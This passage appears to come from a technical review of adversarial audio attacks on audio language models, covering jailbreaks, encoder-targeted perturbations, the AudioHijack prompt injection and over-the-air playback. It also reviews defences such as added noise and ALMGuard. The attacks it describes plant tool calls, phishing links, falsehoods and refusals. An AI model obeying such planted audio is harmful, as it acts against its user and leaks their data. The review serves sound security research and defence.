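All six listeners in the developers' study recognized the spoken sentence, but this reveals little about whether they could hear the perturbation. In the first version, listeners wore headphones, heard each recording once and answered whether it sounded like a particular sentence, which the question quoted in full. The instructions told them to focus on the content and ignore the quality of the pronunciation, so someone who heard the sentence through loud hiss should have answered yes.

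A test of audibility would ask listeners to tell the altered recording from the clean one. Someone who cannot hear the difference should get about half the trials right, and would get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026), which studied a different kind of hidden audio attack, came closer to such a test. Its user study found that, under realistic conditions, people could not distinguish playback containing the attack from background sound alone. WhisperInject's listening test supports the narrower claim that a person would still understand the question about the weather.

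### What a pre-chosen answer gains an attacker

A WhisperInject attacker has the harmful answer before starting to alter the harmless recording, so the second stage gives someone who wants that information only a less reliable way to get the same text. The first stage does produce new text, but it requires white-box access, and someone with that access has simpler options, such as fine-tuning away the model's refusals. Souly and colleagues noted in 2024 that open models without safety training were already freely available, though less capable than the leading closed ones. To someone seeking information, WhisperInject matters only if it extracts better information than those alternatives, which its success rates do not measure.

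Jailbreaks may also make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues ran 37 text jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to comply with harmful requests, so that a drop in its scores would reflect worse answers and not refusals. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers less useful. The same jailbreaks tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. These jailbreaks altered written prompts, and audio perturbations may behave differently.

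An attacker might want to expose someone else to harmful content by making a voice assistant abuse its user, give dangerous advice in a trusted voice or embarrass the company that runs it. It doesn't matter if this attacker already knows the answer, and being able to choose its exact words helps. A full experimental run took 15 to 20 hours on a high-end graphics card, but that time matters less for this kind of attack because one recording could reach many people.

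The two attackers call for different measures of success. StrongREJECT suits the one who wants information, because it scores how specific and convincing an answer is. But it can give a low score to brief abuse that would still hurt the listener. A moderation classifier is a better fit for the attacker who wants to expose someone to harmful content, provided that researchers correct for its false alarms. Reporting how often the model produces the chosen message would also help, since an attacker who wants to plant false medical advice gains little from an unrelated insult.

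For an attacker to expose someone else, the recording must also work on the model that person uses, despite any changes to the sound before it gets there. The developers did not test playback in a room. In the paper's first version, they wrote that preliminary experiments suggested some transfer to other models, but they gave no results. Gupta and colleagues' perturbations all became less effective when re-recorded at close range in a quiet room. WhisperInject's louder perturbations might remain more effective, but they would also be easier for the intended victim to hear.

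## Attacks on a shared audio encoder, and on audio and text together

WhisperInject targets an exact answer, and its gradients have to pass through the whole model. An attacker can instead choose the internal state that the audio should produce, without specifying an answer. If that state is the audio encoder's output, the attacker does not need the language model's parameters. This would widen the threat, because many developers build on the same few open encoders, such as Whisper's, and keep the rest of the model private.

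### Choosing a state instead of an answer

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, tried this on Qwen2-Audio. They synthesized a recording of a chosen phrase and ran it through the encoder, which gave a sequence of vectors h₁ to h_T. Then they searched for one perturbation δ that would bring the encoder's output close to this sequence for any spoken carrier x:

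minimize the average over x of (1/T) Σₜ [ 1 − cos( Enc(x + δ)ₜ , hₜ ) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here cos is the cosine similarity, so each term is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

An attack that optimizes for a chosen answer can use any internal state that makes that answer likely, including states that no ordinary speech would produce. The encoder objective instead targets the state that a particular spoken phrase would produce, and it does not specify the answer. If the match were perfect, the language model would receive nearly the same input as if someone had spoken the phrase, so it should refuse a hidden harmful request just as it would a spoken one. In the band-removal audit, Qwen2-Audio gave almost no harmful answers to plainly spoken requests, so even a perfect imitation of one would help an attacker little. At best, the method could hide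 a jailbreak that already works when spoken.

An attacker might hope to push the encoder into a state that makes the model stop refusing, but it is unclear where such a state would be. Foo and Lee found no such state in their projector tests. They also removed a direction inside the encoder, but that test was uninformative because only 2% to 3% of the removed component survived the encoder's final steps.

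### One perturbation for many speakers

Ziv and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of three phrases: a wake phrase containing the model's name, a command to unlock a door, and a threat to delete the user's data. They trained the perturbations on audiobook recordings and tested them on 1,000 new recordings from each of three sources. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's transcription matched the phrase exactly, apart from punctuation and capitals.

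| Phrase | Phone-quality speech | Audiobooks | One-second commands | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | 78.1% | 79.4% | 61.0% | 72.8% |
| Door command | 97.7% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 92.6% |
| Threat | 92.0% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 91.5% |
| Random noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The random-noise result is unsurprising because noise would almost never produce one particular phrase by chance. The wake phrase did worst even though the scoring also accepted common misspellings of the name. Ziv and colleagues suggest that one-second clips are too short for it. But the threat, a longer phrase, succeeded 93.6% of the time on the same clips, so length cannot be the whole explanation. An unusual name may also be harder for the model to transcribe.

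The perturbations were limited to an ε of 0.02, which Ziv and colleagues describe as subtle because the spectrograms look nearly identical. On speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation that reached this limit in every sample would give an SNR of 14 dB. Many listeners would probably hear the perturbation as noise.

The paper tests steering a model to a phrase, which is different from overcoming a refusal. None of the three phrases is a request for content that safety training should make the model withhold, and a transcript does not show what the model would do with the words. Ziv and colleagues write that access to the encoder is enough to cause severe misalignment even when the language model is heavily aligned, but their experiment cannot support that claim because it had no harmful requests and no refusal rates. It does show that Qwen2-Audio can transcribe words that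 nobody spoke, regardless of who is speaking in the carrier. Hidden speech is therefore a workable method of attack, although this is no evidence that perturbations aimed at an answer work the same way. A hidden command to unlock a door may not need to overcome any refusal, because an assistant is supposed to unlock the door for its user.

Leaving out the language model also halved the memory the search needed and cut the time per step to about a quarter. Ziv and colleagues compared the two methods' memory use and speed but not their success. They also attacked only one model, so the danger to private models with the same encoder remained a prediction. In their later hijacking study, however, Chen and colleagues successfully attacked a commercial model that shared an encoder with their open model but had a different language model.

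### Different encoders and louder perturbations

Models with different encoders are a harder case. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attacked three models that take video and text as well as sound. An attack counted as successful if the model gave any wrong answer to a question about a video that it had answered correctly before the attack, so these were not jailbreaks.

The main target was VideoLLaMA2, an open model. On one test set, pushing the encoder's output away from the clean output succeeded 89% of the time. Pushing the language model's hidden states away from their clean values succeeded 15% of the time, and trying to lower the probability of the correct answer succeeded 10% of the time. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the critical weak point. This ranking may be unreliable, because the 10% may reflect a poor search more than a poor objective.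 In other runs, trying to lower the correct answer's probability succeeded anywhere from 2% to 93% of the time, depending on the length of the search and the amount of training data. Hussain and colleagues also report that results were sensitive to the random starting point.

To see whether one encoder's weakness carried over to others, the team measured the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed outputs. A perturbation computed on VideoLLaMA2's encoder lowered the similarity to 0.50 on that encoder, but only to between 0.62 and 0.96 on others. The method had much less effect on the newer Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, where perturbations computed on each model's own encoder lowered the similarity to only 0.74 and 0.93, respectively.

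These figures suggest that an encoder attack depends on the particular encoder, but they don't address Ziv and colleagues' main worry, which is about models that share an encoder. However, VideoLLaMA2's perturbation, computed on a BEATs-type encoder, also ruined Whisper's transcripts, which Hussain and colleagues attribute to the amount of distortion. They describe the distortion as low, but by their own measure the perturbation had about 1.5 times as much energy as the original sound.

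Their budgets were far larger than those in most jailbreak studies. The encoder attack succeeded 49% of the time with an ε of 0.3. Raising ε to 0.7 added less than three points, for a rate of 52%, and an ε of 1.0, the loudest the format allows, brought it to 74%. As in Gupta and colleagues' SALMONN runs, a larger budget did not reliably help the search, so a failed attack at one budget is weak evidence that a model is safe at that budget.

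### A suffix and a sound computed together

An attacker who can type as well as play sound has a second input to optimize. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, introduced a joint attack called JAMA for this situation. The harmful request is typed. The attack adds a string of tokens, s, after the request and a perturbation, δ, to an unrelated recording, x. The objective is aimed at the answer:

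minimize −(1/Q) Σᵢ log P( yᵢ | qᵢ, s, x + δ )

where q₁ to q_Q are the training requests and yᵢ is an agreeable opening for the answer to qᵢ. The search follows the gradient for the sound and tries token substitutions for the text.

The team attacked Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and Gemma 3N, a small open model from Google. They trained on eight AdvBench requests and tested on 480 others, with LlamaGuard as the judge. The carriers were an audiobook, two telephone conversations and a piece of music.

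With text alone, a 16-token suffix succeeded 90.9% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 59% on Qwen2.5-Omni, but even a 64-token suffix succeeded only 3.0% of the time on Gemma 3N. Audio alone was consistently weaker than text alone. The joint attack beat the single-channel attacks on all four models, by a factor of 1.5 to 20 according to Krishnan and colleagues. Against Gemma 3N, the joint attack did well only when the carrier was music.

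The range of 1.5 to 20 is hard to interpret because the possible improvement depends on the starting success rate. Going from 3% to 60% would be a factor of 20, but a rate of 90.9% can rise by a factor of at most 1.1. The comparison between channels also depends on their budgets, because tokens and loudness have no common unit. The perturbations here had an ε of 0.001, a tenth of the limit in the Qwen2-Audio audit, and each had to work for every request. Audio alone might have looked much stronger under a looser limit.

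Krishnan and colleagues disclose that the joint attack at first brought little or no improvement on Qwen2-Audio and Gemma 3N, and that the benefit appeared only after they varied the lengths of the suffix and the recording. The results for the best combinations in their grid therefore partly reflect selection, even though the test requests were new.

They also argue that text and audio act on complementary parts of the model's decision, because pairs that failed separately sometimes worked together. But this could also happen if text and audio had the same kind of effect and those effects added up. For example, if the model stops refusing when the total effect reaches 10, a suffix with an effect of 6 and a sound with an effect of 5 would each fail alone but succeed together.

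Optimizing the two inputs one after the other was four to six times faster than optimizing them together, but success was about ten points lower on average. Sometimes it was higher, for example by about 20 points on Gemma 3N with telephone conversations as carriers. In those cases, the joint search must have missed pairs that it could in principle have found. The two-stage version also had twice as many steps in total.

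### Far from the clean state, or in a misaligned region?

Krishnan and colleagues compared the models' last-layer states under the joint attack, the suffix alone, the perturbation alone, and no attack. They call the last condition the benign baseline, where "benign" means that the input has no suffix or perturbation, not that the question is harmless. The distances therefore measure how far an attack moved a request from its own clean state, not how close it came to the states of harmless requests.

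Both parts of the attack moved the states away from the baseline. Longer suffixes and recordings moved them further and succeeded more often. With the strongest settings, the four conditions formed separate groups, and a simple classifier using two dimensions told them apart 99% of the time. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks operate far from the benign decision boundary.

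Two results in their appendix weaken the case that distance explains why attacks succeed. They could not clearly separate the joint attacks that succeeded from those that failed. The perturbation alone also moved the states further than the suffix alone, yet it was the weaker attack. They suggest that the difference between success and failure may lie in a non-linear feature of the states, or in a small part of the shift that the overall distance hides.

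Suppose a state has two coordinates, r for refusal and u for how unusual the input is, and the model refuses whenever r is above 2. A clean request sits at r = 5 and u = 0. Adding a suffix moves it to r = 1 and u = 3, a distance of 5, and the model complies. Adding a perturbation instead moves the clean request to r = 4.5 and u = 10, a distance of about 10, and the model still refuses. A classifier would separate all three states perfectly, but only r predicts whether the model refuses.

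Researchers who build jailbreak detectors for images have met the same problem. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes detectors that learn only from harmless inputs and flag anything too far from them. One such detector, which measured distance in the middle layers of the model LLaVA, scored 0.994 on an existing test, where 1 is perfect ranking. In that test, however, the harmless examples came from the same collection as the training data and the attacks came from others, so an unfamiliar source could give an attack away. The paper reports that detectors of this kind confuse malicious intent with a mere change in the type of input, and wrongly reject new harmless requests. Its remedy is to compare two distances:

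score = distance to harmless examples − distance to harmful examples

An input that is far from both then gets no high score merely for being strange.

The joint attack needs a similar control. Researchers could attach the same suffix and perturbed recording to harmless requests, or attach random tokens and equally loud noise to harmful ones. If the model's internal states for these inputs fall in the same region as those for successful jailbreaks, the region reflects unusual input.

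Unusual input can still weaken refusals, as the drift corrections by Guo and colleagues showed. But in their models, inputs of the same type drifted by a similar amount whether the model refused or complied. Drift is therefore better understood as something that makes failure more likely than as a sign that a particular request has succeeded.

A coordinate along a refusal direction is more informative than distance. Qian and Li measured this coordinate in Qwen2-Audio for expressive voices. It averaged 0.42 for neutral speech and −0.31 for panicked speech, which had drawn far more harmful answers. They hypothesize that the difference in the coordinate explains the difference in harmful answers, but they also consider a general shift in the input as a possible explanation.

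For the joint attack, researchers could separate the two possible causes by undoing the part of the shift along a tested refusal direction and the remainder in separate interventions. If undoing the remainder alone restores refusals, the model's difficulty with unusual input is at least part of the cause. Undoing the whole shift at once would prove little, because it would recreate the clean state and restore the refusal under either explanation.

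## AudioHijack: perturbed recordings aimed at other people's voice assistants

Meng Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that audited Qwen2-Audio) presented the AudioHijack attack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. Like Ziv and colleagues' hidden command to unlock a door, the attack may not have to overcome a refusal.

### An attacker who is not the user

AudioHijack is a form of audio prompt injection, in which a third party plants sound that makes a model act against its user's wishes. The attacker alters a recording before a user asks an assistant to do something with it, such as transcribe a meeting or identify a song. The attacker cannot see or change the request, which the user may type or speak. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who controls everything the model receives and wants content that the model should withhold.

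An altered recording could reach an assistant in several ways. A user might upload a video or music clip from the web. A participant in an online meeting could feed altered sound to a shared note-taking assistant. Some agents also fetch media from web pages and chat messages on their own, so they may process a recording that their owner never hears. In that case, it would not matter whether a person could notice the perturbation.

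The attack is possible because the language model receives instructions and the material it should work on through the same channel. If a user asks a question aloud about a recording of speech, the model receives both as sound vectors, and nothing guarantees that it will treat only the question as an instruction.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this, because the planted behaviour can be harmless in itself. In *AudioJailbreak*, for example, perturbations computed on eight open models never made OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio answer a harmful request. The researchers then played attack sounds after ordinary questions to make the model refuse with a set rude phrase. It gave that phrase at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of questions, depending on the source model. The attack sounds also included the instruction as audible speech, so GPT-4o-Audio may have followed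 the words more than the perturbation.

### Thirteen models and six kinds of misbehaviour

AudioHijack requires white-box access. It searches for a change to a recording that makes the model give a response the attacker chose. It averages the loss over many sample requests so that the recording also works with requests the attacker did not anticipate. The search also favours changes that increase the model's attention to the recording, meaning the weight the recording has in predicting the next token.

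Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models, including Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN, Kimi-Audio and Phi-4. The chosen responses covered six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing an ordinary request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, adopting a persona and misusing tools. For each response, the team trained a recording on 100 requests and tested it on 100 others.

The study ran 13,000 trials of the five kinds of misbehaviour that do not involve tools. The chosen text appeared word for word in 89% to 95% of answers, depending on the misbehaviour. Three language models used as judges detected the intended behaviour in 84% to 94% of cases. Only three of the tested models could use tools, and their average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across the tool tests, which set both ends of the study's overall range.

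SpeechGPT was the exception, with success rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves the search few options. Two other models that use discrete tokens have vocabularies of more than 16,000 and were about as vulnerable as the rest. SpeechGPT may still not be robust, since AdvWave, which was designed for discrete tokens, succeeded against it in more than half of attempts.

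Judging by the refusal results, gradient searches can make models refuse harmless requests as well as comply with harmful ones. A search's success alone is therefore not evidence that it has found a misaligned region, a special gap in safety training. Unlike an attack on an ordinary request, though, a jailbreak may still have to overcome the model's tendency to refuse.

An attacker needs only a rough idea of what people might ask, because the text of the user's request made little difference to whether the attack worked. The success rate barely changed with the length of typed requests and fell slightly for spoken requests longer than 100 tokens. In a separate test on Voxtral-Mini, recordings trained on a single pair of requests, one typed and one spoken, worked on only 18% to 65% of new requests, while those trained on many worked on more than 77%. Even with a fifth as many training requests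 as in the main experiment, the success rate stayed above 64% for every kind of misbehaviour.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to competition for attention between the recording and the request. When an attack failed on a new request, the model had given more weight to the request and less to the recording. Rewarding attention to the recording during the search raised success by 11 to 33 points for recordings trained on one pair of requests, but by only 1 to 14 points for those trained on many. This is better evidence than a correlation because the team changed the attention and success rose. But the extra reward alters the whole search, so the recordings may also differ in other ways that help the attack.

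With a 15-second perturbation, the attack's success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute clip. Perturbing 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised it to 89%, so length alone offers little protection. This test used only the smallest model, Gemma 3n, and one misbehaviour, claiming to hear nothing.

The claim that people cannot hear the changes is less well supported than the success rates. Chen and colleagues report an average SNR of 28.6 to 30.1 dB, so the perturbation had roughly a thousandth of the recording's energy. They measured this against an already processed version of the carrier, so the difference from the untouched original is probably larger. Futurism, a technology news site, described the sounds as completely undetectable to the human ear, but the experiments included no human listeners.

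### From a planted sentence to a completed action

In the tool tests, each model had four tools, for searching the web, downloading a file, listing calendar entries and sending an email. In some tests, the chosen response was the tool call itself, in machine-readable format. In others, it was a sentence announcing the action, and the model then had to write the call. In the most demanding test, the model had to read the user's calendar and then email the entries to the attacker.

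| Planted action | Ultravox | Phi-4 | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, as a tool call | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Web search, as a sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| File download, as a tool call | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| File download, as a sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Calendar, then email, as a sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Each figure is the product of three rates: how often the model attempted the call, how often an attempted call had valid syntax, and how often a valid call ran with the right arguments. For Voxtral-Mini's chained action, that is 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59. Nearly all the loss came from calls the model never made. Voxtral-Mini wrote the planted sentence in 89% of trials, but then often asked the user for confirmation instead of sending the email.

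The gap between 89% and 59% shows that forcing the opening of an answer does not guarantee how the model will continue. In a milder form of this, two other models, VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni, sometimes stated a planted falsehood and then corrected it. In most trials, though, the models continued from the planted opening. This is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because a model has much less reason to refuse a web search than a request for dangerous instructions.

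Voxtral-Mini did not always generate a request for confirmation, and a perturbation might suppress one, so its developers could not rely on these requests. An application that holds every outgoing email until the user approves it would not depend on the model's output.

Chen and colleagues attribute the higher success of ready-made tool calls in the table to training that has over-optimized the models for structured output. A simpler explanation is that a ready-made call leaves the model less to do. A model that starts from a sentence still has to pick the right tool and fill in the arguments, and it can get either wrong.

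### Commercial models with shared parameters

An attacker rarely has the parameters of a commercial model, but may have those of a closely related one. Chen and colleagues tested three commercial models through the developers' APIs. For Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral's Voxtral Mini, they computed the recordings using the models' openly released counterparts. They reused the Voxtral Mini recordings for the third model, Mistral's Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion.

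| Misbehaviour | Phi-4 (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The two models with close open counterparts misbehaved in 52% to 98% of trials, and the one that shared only the encoder did so in 14% to 65%. Averaged over the six kinds of misbehaviour, the rates are about 75% and 72% for the first two models and 45% for the third. The team used 50 trials for each kind, so a difference of ten percentage points between two rates for single kinds of misbehaviour could easily be chance.

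All these trials used attacks that had already succeeded on the local model. Recordings not selected this way would probably succeed less often, although a real attacker could also test recordings locally first. Even with this selection, nearly half of the phishing attacks failed when moved from the open Voxtral Mini to Mistral's hosted version of it. The hosted version may differ slightly from the open one or wrap requests in different text, and the models also choose their words partly at random.

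The Voxtral Small results are the best available test of Ziv and colleagues' prediction that a shared encoder would endanger models whose other parameters are private, but they support it only partly. Chen and colleagues computed the recordings using all of Voxtral Mini, not just its encoder. The two Voxtral models also come from one developer and may share training data and methods, which could help an attack transfer. In *GRM*, four models with encoders from the same version of Whisper shared much less vulnerability. Testing another developer's model that uses Voxtral's encoder would help separate the encoder's effect from that of shared training data and methods.

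Coarse behaviours carried over to Voxtral Small more often than precise ones. Refusals carried over in 65% of trials, but a phishing link, which needs every character to be right, did so in only 14%. If the recordings had worked solely by exploiting quirks of the smaller language model, few should have affected a different one. The encoder's output may therefore carry something that both language models interpret in roughly the same way, as the hidden-speech explanation would predict. But a model might occasionally show the easiest misbehaviours with a clean recording too, and the comparison didn't include clean recordings to measure how often.

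Chen and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to Microsoft and Mistral. In a statement to IEEE Spectrum, reprinted by Futurism, Microsoft thanked the researchers and noted that they had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers often build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further protections. Mistral did not respond to IEEE Spectrum.

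Microsoft is right about what the study covered. The team defined the tools itself and acknowledges that it examined no complete platforms or devices. An application with a confirmation step might have stopped many of the tool calls. In its reply, however, Microsoft leaves that protection to the developers who use the model and does not dispute that the model itself can be hijacked. Extra layers of protection would also do less against false statements or phishing links, which reach the user in the answer without a tool call.

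### Sound played through the air

Futurism illustrated the threat with a video that plays in the background and hijacks a nearby phone or smart speaker. The AudioHijack study did not test this scenario, since it gave the models its recordings as files. Playing a recording aloud is harder because loudspeakers, rooms and microphones all change the sound, as Gupta and colleagues' re-recordings had already shown.

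In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) tested playback against Qwen2-Audio. The team, from Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, first released its results in July 2025. The researchers computed short noises meant to make the model write a wake phrase, a command to delete calendar events, or a command to send money. When given to the model as audio files, the noises succeeded every time, at both lengths and both loudness limits tested.

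The team then played noises through the speaker of a Chromebook laptop, recorded them on an iPhone 15 and gave the recordings to the model. Noises computed without regard to playback never worked. When the search simulated some of the distortions that playback causes, the success rate was 0%, 70% or 100%, depending on which distortions it included.

The 100% success rate comes from a limited test. Each rate is based on ten answers with different random seeds, which vary the model's choice of words but not the room, the devices or their positions. The paper does not give the distance between the laptop and the phone. The noises played with no user speaking over them. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote the phrase, even though no device woke up or moved any money. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that real assistants may have separate wake-word detectors and may ask for a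 password before a payment.

The wake phrase still appeared every time when the model was told to ignore background noise. But the attack became fragile once the noise was played aloud and recorded. A noise supplied as a file still worked after a 20% change in sample rate, while the recorded version failed after every sample-rate change the team tried. The recorded version survived mild noise reduction but failed after full-strength noise reduction and after compression by a neural network. The noises had not been optimized to withstand these treatments, and Sadasivan and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about them could adapt.

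They also computed noise meant only to disrupt the model's understanding of a user's speech. On 2,000 clips of read speech, the louder version raised the word error rate to 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar size. At a tenth of that amplitude, the rates were 28% and 21%. In a smaller test with 25 recordings, the computed noise again did more damage than random noise when played through the air. An attacker who only wants to disrupt an assistant could also play any loud sound.

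*AudioJailbreak* shows more clearly how distance affects success. Its researchers tested eight open models, with ten tries per question, in a 10-by-4-metre room with an air conditioner running and traffic noise and conversation outside. One loudspeaker played a user's question, then another on the opposite side of an iPhone played the attack, which was again designed to produce a rude refusal.

| Distance | Tries that succeeded, eight models | Tries that succeeded, Qwen2-Audio | Questions with at least one success, Qwen2-Audio |
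|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66–84% | 82% | 100% |
| 2 metres | 40–68% | 66% | 90% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 42% | 68% |

The last two columns suggest that some questions resist the attack much better than others. If every try at 3 metres had an independent 42% chance, the share of questions with at least one success in ten would be

1 − (1 − 0.42)¹⁰ ≈ 0.996

In fact, the attack worked at least once on 68% of the questions and failed every time on the rest. Replaying a sound many times would therefore help an attacker less than the single-try success rate suggests.

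In tests on the older Qwen-Audio, attacks on a user's question failed completely when the search for a perturbation ignored room echo, even with no limit on the perturbation's size. The audio contained a spoken instruction that anyone in the room could have heard. Neither playback study tested whether a sound that a bystander would overlook can reliably make an assistant perform an action.

### Injection without the model's parameters

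Some attackers do not need gradients. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who has no access to the model's parameters and overlaps a user's speech with spoken instructions that people find hard to notice or understand. They measured how often 11 audio agents followed the planted instruction instead of the user's. A preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so 69.1% of the time on average.

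These sounds are literally hidden speech. They are not adversarial perturbations, because nobody computed them against a model. Their success shows that a model can act on words that its user misses. This makes hidden speech a more plausible explanation for some computed attacks, but it doesn't show that those attacks work this way. The success of these sounds also shows that keeping a model's parameters private does not protect it from every kind of audio prompt injection.

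Liu and colleagues tried selected attacks on the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in AI agent, and reported their findings to the vendors. Tests with volunteers confirmed that some attacks work outside the laboratory software, but they describe their physical tests as evidence about particular cases. The 69.1% comes from a sandbox that logged the tool calls each model tried to make, and Liu and colleagues caution that a real product would not necessarily carry out the same actions.

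## Defences tested against perturbed audio

Many of the attacks described so far depend on fine detail in the sound, so an obvious defence is to disturb that detail. A defence that still works when the attacker expects it is harder to build. Researchers have mostly tested defences against perturbations computed on an undefended model, which can make almost any disturbance look effective.

### Noise added to the input

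In 2024, Peri and colleagues tested a defence against their own attack. It adds random white noise to every recording before the model processes it. Speech encoders usually cope well with noise, so the added noise should mask the perturbation while leaving the words intelligible. Without the defence, the attack succeeded on 90% to 94% of recordings, depending on the model. Adding noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 60 dB reduced the attack's success rate to between 3% and 8%, and stronger noise reduced it to less than 5%.

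Noise at 60 dB undid more than 90% of the successful attacks, although it was not much stronger than the perturbations, which had SNRs of 62 to 68 dB. In the linear toy example, such noise would hardly matter, because random changes mostly cancel. Peri and colleagues stopped each search at its first success, so the perturbations had only just worked, which may explain part of the result. But even in such borderline cases, noise would push only about half back to a refusal in a linear model. These attacks must therefore depend on a precise pattern, as the band-removal experiments also suggested for Qwen2-Audio.

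The noise made the models somewhat less useful. On 100 harmless questions, the share of helpful answers fell by 7 to 9 points with noise at 60 dB and by 8 to 12 points at 30 dB. Oddly, the drop was only slightly larger at 30 dB, where the noise had about 32 times the amplitude. Some of the drop may be due to chance, although all three models got worse.

Louder noise causes more transcription errors. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) tested three noise levels on Qwen2-Audio, and each stopped at least 96% of attacks. The quietest raised the word error rate from 2.6% to 7.3% on clearly read speech and from 5.3% to 21.3% on harder recordings. The loudest raised these rates to 28% and 58%.

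### Filters and a protective perturbation

Jin and colleagues presented the ALMGuard defence at NeurIPS 2025 and compared it with simpler treatments, including added noise, smoothing and downsampling. Smoothing replaces each sample with an average of its neighbours. Downsampling converts the recording to 14,000 samples a second and back, which discards everything above 7 kHz. The table gives attack success rates for AdvWave, which appends a sound to the request, and AdvWave-P, which perturbs the whole recording. The last column is the word error rate on ordinary speech.

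| Defence | Qwen2-Audio, AdvWave | Qwen2-Audio, AdvWave-P | LLaMA-Omni, AdvWave | LLaMA-Omni, AdvWave-P | Word error rate, Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 80.8% | 78.1% | 79.0% | 6.9% |
| Added noise | 3.7% | 13.6% | 54.8% | 54.6% | 12.1% |
| Smoothing | 7.1% | 29.2% | 56.5% | 53.8% | 8.7% |
| Downsampling | 10.6% | 34.8% | 54.2% | 53.5% | 7.9% |
| ALMGuard | 3.1% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8.7% |

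The three simple treatments may have completely removed the attack's effect on LLaMA-Omni, even though the success rate was still 54% to 57% after each one. Other studies found that this model gives harmful answers to 41% to 52% of unaltered requests, and filtering the audio cannot make the model refuse requests it would have answered without the attack.

ALMGuard works differently. It uses the attackers' own method to compute a universal perturbation that makes the model refuse jailbreaks, and the defender adds this perturbation to every input. Jin and colleagues apply it to the spectrogram, because perturbing the waveform did more harm to ordinary use. Let a(x) be a jailbreak version of a harmful request x, M the conversion to a spectrogram and y a standard refusal. The defender solves

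minimize the average of L( F( M(a(x)) + m·δ ), y ) over δ, subject to |m·δ| ≤ ε

Here ε limits the change to each spectrogram value, and the mask m is 1 in selected mel bands and 0 elsewhere. To choose the bands, Jin and colleagues compute a score for each band f:

s_f = (average gradient of the refusal loss) / (average gradient of the transcription loss)

A band scores high if changing it strongly promotes refusals but barely disturbs speech recognition. The *GRM* attack ranks bands in a similar way, but to prevent refusals. For most models, the defence perturbs only the 48 highest-scoring bands of 128. On Qwen2-Audio, perturbing all 128 bands raised the word error rate to 26.9% and was no better at stopping AdvWave-P.

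The team computed the protective perturbation from 50 spoken requests and three kinds of attack, then tested it on six. The perturbation had not been trained on Gupta and colleagues' universal attack, but it cut that attack's average success across four models from 29.3% to 1.9%. It was much less effective against persuasive wording read aloud, which succeeded 36.0% of the time with the defence and 41.2% without it. The 4.6% in the paper's summary matches the average for AdvWave alone. The average over all six attacks is 14.6%.

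Much of ALMGuard's advantage over plain noise comes from LLaMA-Omni. On the other three models, the AdvWave, AdvWave-P and Gupta attacks succeeded 9% of the time on average with added noise and 6% with ALMGuard. On one of those models, Lyra-Base, noise did better against AdvWave, which succeeded 0.2% of the time with noise and 10.6% with ALMGuard.

Jin and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of "safety shortcuts", input patterns that trigger safe behaviour in well-aligned models. The LLaMA-Omni results suggest that the perturbation produces refusals as well as disrupting attacks. But AudioHijack could also make models refuse harmless requests, so a gradient search may be able to find such a pattern even without a special safety mechanism in the model. A random pattern of the same size in the same frequency bands would be a useful control.

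The defence's effect on ordinary use varied between models. On a scale of 1 to 10, a judge's rating of Qwen2-Audio's answers fell from 6.25 to 5.69, while Lyra-Base's rose slightly. The rating for Qwen2.5-Omni, the most capable of the four, fell from 7.26 to 6.02, and no other defence took it below 7.2. The team had perturbed all 128 bands for this model because perturbing fewer did not stop the attacks based on wording. The tests of ordinary use did not measure how often the defence makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound risky, which is the problem a perturbation aimed at refusal would be most likely to cause.

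### Repairing activations inside the model

Djanibekov and colleagues tried to undo the attack inside the model. They computed perturbations for 246 harmful questions from AdvBench, each in three synthetic voices, and succeeded 79% of the time on Qwen2-Audio. They then looked for the neurons that the perturbations disturbed most. For neuron i, with activation Aᵢ, the sensitivity is the average change over the L positions of the input:

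ΔAᵢ = (1/L) Σₙ | Aᵢ(xₙ + δₙ) − Aᵢ(xₙ) |

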